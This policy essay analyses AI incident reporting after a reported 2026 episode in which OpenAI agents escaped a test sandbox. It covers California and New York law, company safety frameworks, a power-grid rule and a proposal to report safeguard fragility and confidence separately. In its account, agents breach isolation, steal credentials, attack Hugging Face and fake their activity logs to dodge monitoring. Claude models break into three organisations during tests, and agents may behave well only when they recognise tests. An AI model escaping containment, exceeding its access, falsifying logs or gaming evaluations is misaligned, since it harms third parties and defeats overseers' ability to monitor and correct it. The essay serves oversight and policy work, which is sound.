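*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local, describes a legislative hearing on 10 August about the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

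KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not cover the escape because it applies only to incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running.

The text of the law is more open to dispute. A model's deception of its developer can qualify as an incident even if it hurts no one. The law excludes deception in tests designed to produce it, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. METR reported after the hearing that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. The better argument for the state's position is that the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and the law does not define how large an increase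 in risk is material.

California's legislators limited the reporting of hacking incidents to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill also covered the potential for serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York's earlier definition, given in JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, included events that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, for example through "failure of safeguards". The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify under that wording. But New York adopted California's definition when it amended its law in March 2026. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a similar attack next year might go unreported there too.

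Thresholds based on harm exclude most of the evidence about fragility. Near misses are usually more common than disasters and happen while there is still time to repair the system. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

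### Proposals for better records

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Both changes would help bring an attack like the one on Hugging Face within the rules. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules on which data developers must keep. The retained data could show which defences held. Developers would have to plan repairs and regulators would check that they were made, filling another gap in the American laws.

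Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that the laws cover the wrong systems. California and New York define advanced models by the computing power used to train them, but the danger from an agent also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where it is used. Developers often cannot see what happens to a model after others download it, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain. They also call for standards for describing and analysing incidents. Without these, two companies could describe the same failure so differently that nobody could compare their reports. A model may also have learned to mislead the people investigating it, and they say researchers have no reliable solution to this problem.

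Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine industries, including nuclear power, aviation, medicine and dams. They distinguish between system flaws, near misses and actual harm, a finer division than the OECD's. They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because each may know something different. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. An AI company's engineers, its customers and the firms that its agents attack could also each know different things about an incident.

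### A sample record for the Hugging Face incident

The following table applies the nuclear precursor approach to the attack. It is an illustration based on public accounts, with the blanks marked.

| Field | Public facts | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A test of hacking ability, with safety filters switched off | How many similar tests ended without a breakout |
| Defences breached | Isolation from the internet, through a previously unknown flaw; barriers between OpenAI's computers; Hugging Face's access controls, partly with stolen credentials | Whether closing any one of these gaps would have stopped the attack |
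| Defences left | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down; some agents refused to take part | Which of OpenAI's own defences held |
| Residual damage | Compromised credentials on four other platforms; keys and code left in OpenAI's package service | Whether anyone has found everything the agents left; how far the message board affected later training |
| Repair | Hugging Face replaced some credentials; OpenAI rebuilt the service and withdrew the main model | Whether the repairs would withstand a new attack |
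| Other unknowns | OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were responsible | What its staff knew earlier; whether the agents would have done something worse |

The safety filters appear under the trigger because OpenAI, not the agents, disabled them before the test began. Restoring them therefore requires a decision about future tests rather than a repair.

Much of the missing information concerns OpenAI's defences and repairs, which are most relevant to whether the system is still fragile. It is missing partly because of how OpenAI set up the outside investigation. According to Mission Local, the company limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of events. At its request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

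Even the public account changed as investigators learned more. Hugging Face first described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, but its later analysis found about 17,600 over two and a half days. California lets developers amend a report when they learn more but does not require it, so the earlier version could stay in the official record indefinitely.

### Why nobody can yet score it

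Analysts can score a nuclear precursor because they have a model of the steps from an upset to core damage. For an AI attack, the equivalent score would be:

chance of disaster = chance that the next defence fails × chance that the one after it then fails × …

Assessors would first have to agree on what counts as a disaster. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, is one candidate. A company might instead choose permanent loss of control over a model, which could happen without any deaths at first. The same attack could come close to one of these outcomes but not the other.

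Assessors would then need an agreed list of steps and a probability for each. Suppose one assessor gives a 30 per cent chance that Hugging Face misses the intrusion, a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI then fails to stop the agents, and a 1 per cent chance that the agents go on to cause a disaster. Multiplying these gives a 3 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Another assessor might choose 50, 50 and 10 per cent, which gives 250 in 10,000, more than 80 times as high. The public record would not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

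AI agents also make the steps harder to separate. Unlike a broken pump, an agent can look for a way around the next safeguard, and after evading one monitor it may use the same trick on another. An assessor estimating the probability that the second monitor fails therefore has to assume an agent capable of evading the first. Using the second monitor's average failure rate would understate the danger of the attack.

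Better investigations could supply some of the missing numbers. METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents worked together, and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators could answer the last question by running the same model many times in similar situations. This would let them estimate the probability of one step toward disaster, but they would still need a list of the steps and a definition of disaster.

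### The case against asking for more

More detailed reports take staff time and could overwhelm a small government office. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation because it relies on disclosure and incident reports instead of rigid technical rules. The same concern influenced the bill. Legislators addressed opposition by removing a requirement for independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

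Regulators can reduce this burden by asking for a short report first and a full record only in serious cases. METR accepts that a thorough investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one to establish the basic facts sooner. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that California still has to decide how to sort incoming incident information. Nuclear regulators already do this kind of sorting. OpenAI has also shifted its position and asked California to strengthen its rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

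Security is a more serious objection. A list of failed defences and unfinished repairs would help anyone planning the next attack, and it might expose trade secrets. Confidential reporting addresses much of this problem. California's portal accepts confidential reports from developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise favours getting timely information to the people who can act on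 it.

But confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. California's yearly summary has to be anonymous and aggregated. Because it covers so few developers, a summary detailed enough to show which defences failed might also identify the developer. Regulators could let independent researchers study the full records under confidentiality rules, and publish the technical details once the developer has fixed the flaws.

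Companies also fear that a frank report will be used as evidence against them. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against volunteering everything that went wrong. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones. These fines give companies a reason to report incidents that clearly qualify, but not to volunteer a near miss that might not. Wei and Heim found that few industries use the same system both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports.

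They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. If the protection is too broad, a company could escape responsibility by confessing first. A narrower version could stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them act on what they learn from other sources.

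## How AI safety frameworks could track fragility

Better incident reports would help regulators and researchers, but a company has to decide within hours or days whether to keep running a system that has just failed. Rules for that decision fit naturally in the company's safety framework, a public document that explains how it will judge and limit catastrophic risks. Most of these frameworks concentrate on the earlier decision of whether a new model is too capable to release with the available safeguards.

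### What frameworks require after an incident

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks. An incident does not by itself require this extra analysis. If an incident led Anthropic to change its safeguards, the next Risk Report would have to cover any noteworthy change, but that report could be months away. The policy leaves some legal duties to other documents, such as Anthropic's compliance framework for California's SB 53.

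OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which took effect in 2026, includes an incident procedure. Staff judge how severe the incident is, contain it, look for its root cause and work on longer-term fixes. They report it to the authorities where the law requires it, and may hold a retrospective "if needed". The procedure does not require them to test the repaired safeguards before normal use resumes.

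The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the company keep its safety case up to date after release. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) The framework sets no specific duty after an incident.

The EU's code of practice goes furthest. Companies that sign it must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The code gives serious incidents and near misses as examples of such grounds. Companies must also report serious incidents, with deadlines for the first report ranging from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

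| Framework | New assessment after an incident | Report after an incident | Limit on use after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing specific | Changes to safeguards, in the next Risk Report | Nothing specific; the company may pause whenever it chooses |
| OpenAI | Root cause investigation; retrospective optional | To authorities, where the law requires | Containment "if necessary" |
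| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the incident undermines the case for accepting the risk | Yes, within 2 to 15 days for a first report | Yes, if the risk is no longer acceptable |

In the summer of 2026, the companies did more than these documents required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded to the Hugging Face attack by immediately stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

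OpenAI was this cautious partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. A stronger attacker and weaker defences both justify a pause, but engineers can repair only the defences.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company planned an independent review by METR. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve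 safety* (2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

### One rating for weakness and doubt

None of the four frameworks requires a company to report the condition of its safeguards separately from its confidence in the risk estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to doing this in practice. It first addresses hazard, arguing that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". It then addresses fragility, arguing that if such misalignment did exist, the safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A separate list of limitations gives reasons for doubt, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

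The second claim would be more useful with a range. "Somewhat likely" could describe safeguards that reliably stop 60 per cent of attempts, which engineers would need to strengthen, or safeguards that might stop anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent, which they would need to test.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal advisory group reviews a Safeguards Report alongside a separate report on the model's capabilities, then judges the remaining risk to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. The group could use the same format after an incident. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally do not specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

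Companies usually handle uncertainty by adding a safety margin. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it may treat the model as if it had. This is sensible when mistakes could be catastrophic. But the model then gets the same label as one that has clearly reached that level, and anyone who sees only the label cannot tell whether more testing might change it. The EU code also calls for a single margin that allows for later gains in capability, errors in the assessment and ways around the safeguards.

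### Proposals that come close

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, draws a distinction similar to the one between fragility and shocks (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). In a "state of vulnerability", AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of human control. A "catalyst" then turns this vulnerability into a disaster. The catalyst might be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger entirely.

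They think society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Small yearly chances add up over a long period, but only if the vulnerability lasts and nobody makes catalysts rarer.

Stix and colleagues advise restricting what a system can reach and may do, because people can control these things without fully understanding the model. After an incident, a company could withdraw an agent's permission to install software the same day, long before it found out why the agent had misbehaved. However, Stix and colleagues do not estimate probabilities, and their state of vulnerability covers the access AI systems have across society, so a company would still have to measure how easily its own safeguards fail.

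*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when prevention fails. It proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry could then reveal gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to shut down a stolen model. A company might also post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

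A plan for what to do if safeguards are badly weakened does not depend on an accurate forecast, so people who disagree about the chance of disaster could still agree on it. But the plan is useful only if someone is measuring the safeguards.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about predictions of superintelligence, recommends both resilience and research to reduce uncertainty. Resilience means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy, and argue that restricting AI to a few organisations could create single points of failure. Their proposals address both fragility and uncertainty for society as a whole, but do not include a method for deciding whether a particular incident calls for resilience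 or research.

The workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe covered methods that could supply the numbers, including Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which comes from cybersecurity. FAIR estimates how often attacks occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses would be, with a probability distribution for each. Vulnerability here means the chance that an attack succeeds, which corresponds to fragility. The width of its distribution expresses the uncertainty, so FAIR already separates the two. Its designers had human attackers in mind, though, and Jackson and colleagues warn that it cannot represent the rapid growth of AI capabilities. Simple versions also tend to treat the factors as independent.

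### The power-grid rule

Electricity grids must be able to lose any one major part, such as a power station or a transmission line, without the failure spreading. Engineers call this rule N−1, because a system with N parts has to cope with N minus one. When a part fails, the power usually stays on, but the grid may no longer be able to survive a second loss. Operators then have a limited time to restore that ability, for example by changing which power stations run or, as a last resort, by cutting off some customers.

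The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets grid reliability standards for the United States. Operators must assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if it lost another part. Exceeding certain limits could cause a cascade of failures, so operators may not exceed one of these for longer than the time set for it, which is never more than 30 minutes. Under another standard, operators who suddenly lose a large power source generally have 15 minutes to rebalance supply and demand, then 90 more to rebuild their reserves.

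Operators have to know what condition the grid is in, but the rule does not require anyone to forecast which line will fail next. If their monitoring tools fail unexpectedly for 30 minutes or more, NERC's standards require them to notify the regional coordinator and any affected neighbours, even if every power line is working. Central banks similarly monitor banks' capital without predicting the next shock.

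### Ohio, 14 August 2003

When the 2003 blackout began, operators did not know that they had lost their safety margin. According to a 2004 report by a joint American and Canadian task force, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, failed shortly after 2.14 pm without anyone in the control room noticing. At 3.05 pm a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and shut down, although it was carrying less than half its normal limit. The task force concluded that the grid had been in a reliable state until then.

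Under the rules of the time, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to make the system safe again. Its operators took no action because they did not know the line had failed. A second major line failed at 3.32 pm and a third at 3.41 pm. The regional coordinator could not warn them in time, partly because an analyst had repaired its monitoring software that afternoon and forgotten to switch the automatic updates back on. Just before 4.06 pm a fourth line failed, and the cascade that followed cut off power to about 50 million people.

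The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have prevented the cascade. The blackout cut off about 61,800 megawatts, some 40 times as much.

Losing the first line made the grid more fragile. The broken alarms left the operators far too confident, though they did not weaken the grid itself. A report that gave the grid's condition separately from the quality of the monitoring could have raised an alarm at 2.14 pm, almost an hour before the first line failed.

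The timing also shows a weakness in the rule. FirstEnergy could still have been within its deadline when the second line failed, 27 minutes after the first. A deadline protects a system only if operators usually restore the margin before the next shock. OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet the day after tests resumed in July, so a one-week deadline for restoring safeguards would have been too long.

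OpenAI now has two rules that resemble the grid's. It designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service is not enough to give an agent unauthorised internet access. And when its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The second rule makes uncertainty a sufficient reason to stop, even if nothing has broken. But OpenAI has not described a general requirement to measure how much safety margin remains after an incident.

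### A two-line report

The following illustrative scheme applies the grid rule to AI agents. Its figures are invented, and no company is known to use it.

Suppose a company has three safeguards against agents that try to break out of a test. A sandbox isolates the agent's computer, a network block stops the agent from reaching the internet, and a monitor alerts staff who can shut it down. The company tests the safeguards by instructing agents to escape and counting how many succeed. It then repeats the test on an isolated copy of the system, with each safeguard switched off in turn. The company allows no more than 2 per cent of attempts to succeed when any one safeguard is off.

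At first the sandbox misses 10 per cent of attempts, the network block 5 per cent and the monitor 10 per cent. Then there is an incident in which agents discover a way to hide from the monitor, so it now misses every attempt. If the safeguards fail independently, the results are:

| Safeguards in use | Escapes that succeed before the incident | Escapes that succeed after the incident |
|---|---|---|
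| All three | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Sandbox off | 0.5% | 5% |
| Network block off | 1% | 10% |
| Monitor off | 0.5% | 0.5% |

After the incident, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeed with all three safeguards on, which is within the company's limit. One more fault, in the network block, would raise that to 10 per cent, five times the limit. A company that tested only the complete system might be satisfied with the first figure and miss the loss of its margin for another fault.

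The company then reports fragility and confidence separately. For fragility, it gives the share of attempts that succeed when the most important safeguard is missing. For confidence, it gives the range that the evidence allows for that share, the number and date of the tests, and any kinds of attack they left out. The company restricts what its agents may do until the share is back under the limit and the range is narrow enough to trust. It might cut off their internet access or run only tasks that need no code.

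### Same estimate, different action

Suppose two companies have this system, and each has a different incident. Before the incidents, each had run 2,000 tests with the network block off, and escapes had succeeded in 20 of them, or 1 per cent. Afterwards, company A repeats all 2,000 tests, but company B has had time for only 100.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful escapes after the incident | 60 of 2,000 | 3 of 100 |
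| Fragility line (limit 2%) | 3% | 3% |
| Confidence line (95% range) | 2.3% to 3.8% | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| What to do next | Repair the safeguards | Run more tests |
| When to lift the restrictions | After a repair that passes the tests | When tests show that the rate is below 2%, or after a repair |

A report with a single estimate would give 3 per cent for both companies. Company A can be fairly sure that its safeguards have weakened and its escape rate is above the limit, so further tests would mostly delay the repair. Company B may have nothing to repair, because it would see three or more escapes in 100 tests about 8 per cent of the time if its true rate were still 1 per cent, and about a third of the time if the rate were exactly 2 per cent.

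Both companies should restrict their agents in the meantime. Suppose company B then runs another 1,900 tests, bringing its total to 25 escapes in 2,000. Its estimated escape rate falls to 1.25 per cent, with a range of about 0.8 to 1.8 per cent, and it can lift the restrictions without changing any safeguards. If it had started by making repairs, it might have spent weeks replacing a sound sandbox.

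### Precise numbers about the wrong attacks

The first objection is that such figures look more exact than they are. The 95 per cent range covers only chance variation in a particular set of tests. If none of 1,000 staged attacks succeeds, the company can be 95 per cent sure that the success rate is below about 0.3 per cent for attacks of that kind, but it has learned very little about attacks that nobody tried. Nuclear plant models have a similar gap, but Jackson and colleagues consider AI a harder case because general-purpose systems operate in open-ended settings.

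A company can reduce the false precision by reporting broad bands and listing the attacks it left out. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others that gives risk levels in bands and records the assumptions behind them. As with nuclear plant models, comparisons are safer than absolute figures. If three times as many attacks get through in the same tests, something has probably become weaker. The objection still holds against using the fragility line as an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and the company should not present it as one.

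### Passing the test without becoming safer

A company could make its report look better by choosing easy attacks or training its models on the test. The models could also distort the results by behaving well whenever they recognise a test. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 per cent of real cases and at first recognises no tests. If retraining only taught it to recognise 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall to 1 per cent, while the rate in real cases would stay at 5 per cent.

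Outside testers who keep some attacks secret would make it harder for companies to cheat. Companies can also assume the agent is hostile and test the barriers by ordering it to escape, as in the illustration. The agent then has less opportunity to fool the testers by behaving well, although it could still hold back its best attacks. These measures answer the objection fairly well for sandboxes and network blocks, but not for claims about how a model will choose to behave when nobody has ordered it to attack. Anthropic acknowledges that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

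### Safeguards that fail together

Switching off one safeguard at a time can miss a weakness that several share. In the illustration, 0.05 per cent of attempts get past all three safeguards at the start. If agents had a stolen administrator password that disabled all three, and used it in 2 per cent of attempts, at least 2 per cent would succeed, which is at least 40 times as many. Tests that did not include the password would not reveal this weakness.

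This happened in a milder form at OpenAI, where the service that supplied software packages gave many agents a way to meet and a way to get out. OpenAI has since removed some potentially vulnerable shared services. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches could share the agent's blind spots, so more such monitors might add little protection.

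Grid engineers face the same problem. American planning standards require them to study some double failures with a single cause, such as the loss of two circuits on the same towers. An AI company could likewise list what its safeguards share, such as passwords, software, suppliers and underlying models, and test the loss of each item. This answers the objection only for connections that someone has identified. An agent that looks for the unnoticed ones is more dangerous than a storm that happens to hit two lines.

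### Who pays

Monitoring is already expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, and reports that tighter security has been very costly and has delayed its research. The tests may be more affordable. Making 2,000 attempts with each of three safeguards switched off in turn, and 2,000 with all of them on, takes 8,000 runs, while Vaid's experiments on cheating used more than 20,000 agents. Restricting a commercial product during the tests could cost far more than running them.

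Like Manheim, Mengesha expects companies to spend too little on resilience. False alarms also create pressure to relax the rules, and without steady funding, live monitoring tends to turn into occasional check-ins. Similarly, Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause and others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, so it no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

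Cost is therefore a strong objection to a voluntary scheme, but a much weaker one to a rule that applies to every leading company. The grid's reliability standards were largely voluntary in 2003, when FirstEnergy broke several of them. Congress passed a law in 2005 that led to mandatory standards, and power companies have faced fines for violations since 2007. An AI regulator could start with the most dangerous uses, so a small company with a customer service chatbot would not have to run thousands of attacks after every fault.

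### Models that change faster than the tests

A fragility estimate can be out of date by the time a company publishes it, but more frequent assessments can be less thorough. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to as much as six, because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness.

Automation helps with some of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a system that searches for ways around the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the system to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. It declared the goal met in October 2026. A system like this could rerun the same attacks within hours of an incident or a model update. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and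 the comparison covered only one kind of safeguard.

The company can also keep the model fixed while it restores the safety margin. If it installs a new model and a new monitor at the same time, it will not be able to tell which one caused a change in the test results. If it has to replace the model, it can test the old and new versions against the same barriers. After each update, the company should report greater uncertainty about fragility until it has repeated the tests, even if its estimate of fragility has not changed.

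Some tests cannot go any faster, because staff need time to take part in drills and investigators may need months to discover whether training on a compromised system has changed a model's behaviour. The objection still applies to these tests unless the company slows its updates. A grid operator who cannot assess the power system in time is not allowed to assume that it is sound. An AI company that cannot finish its tests before the next release could follow the same principle by delaying the release or giving the new model less access.
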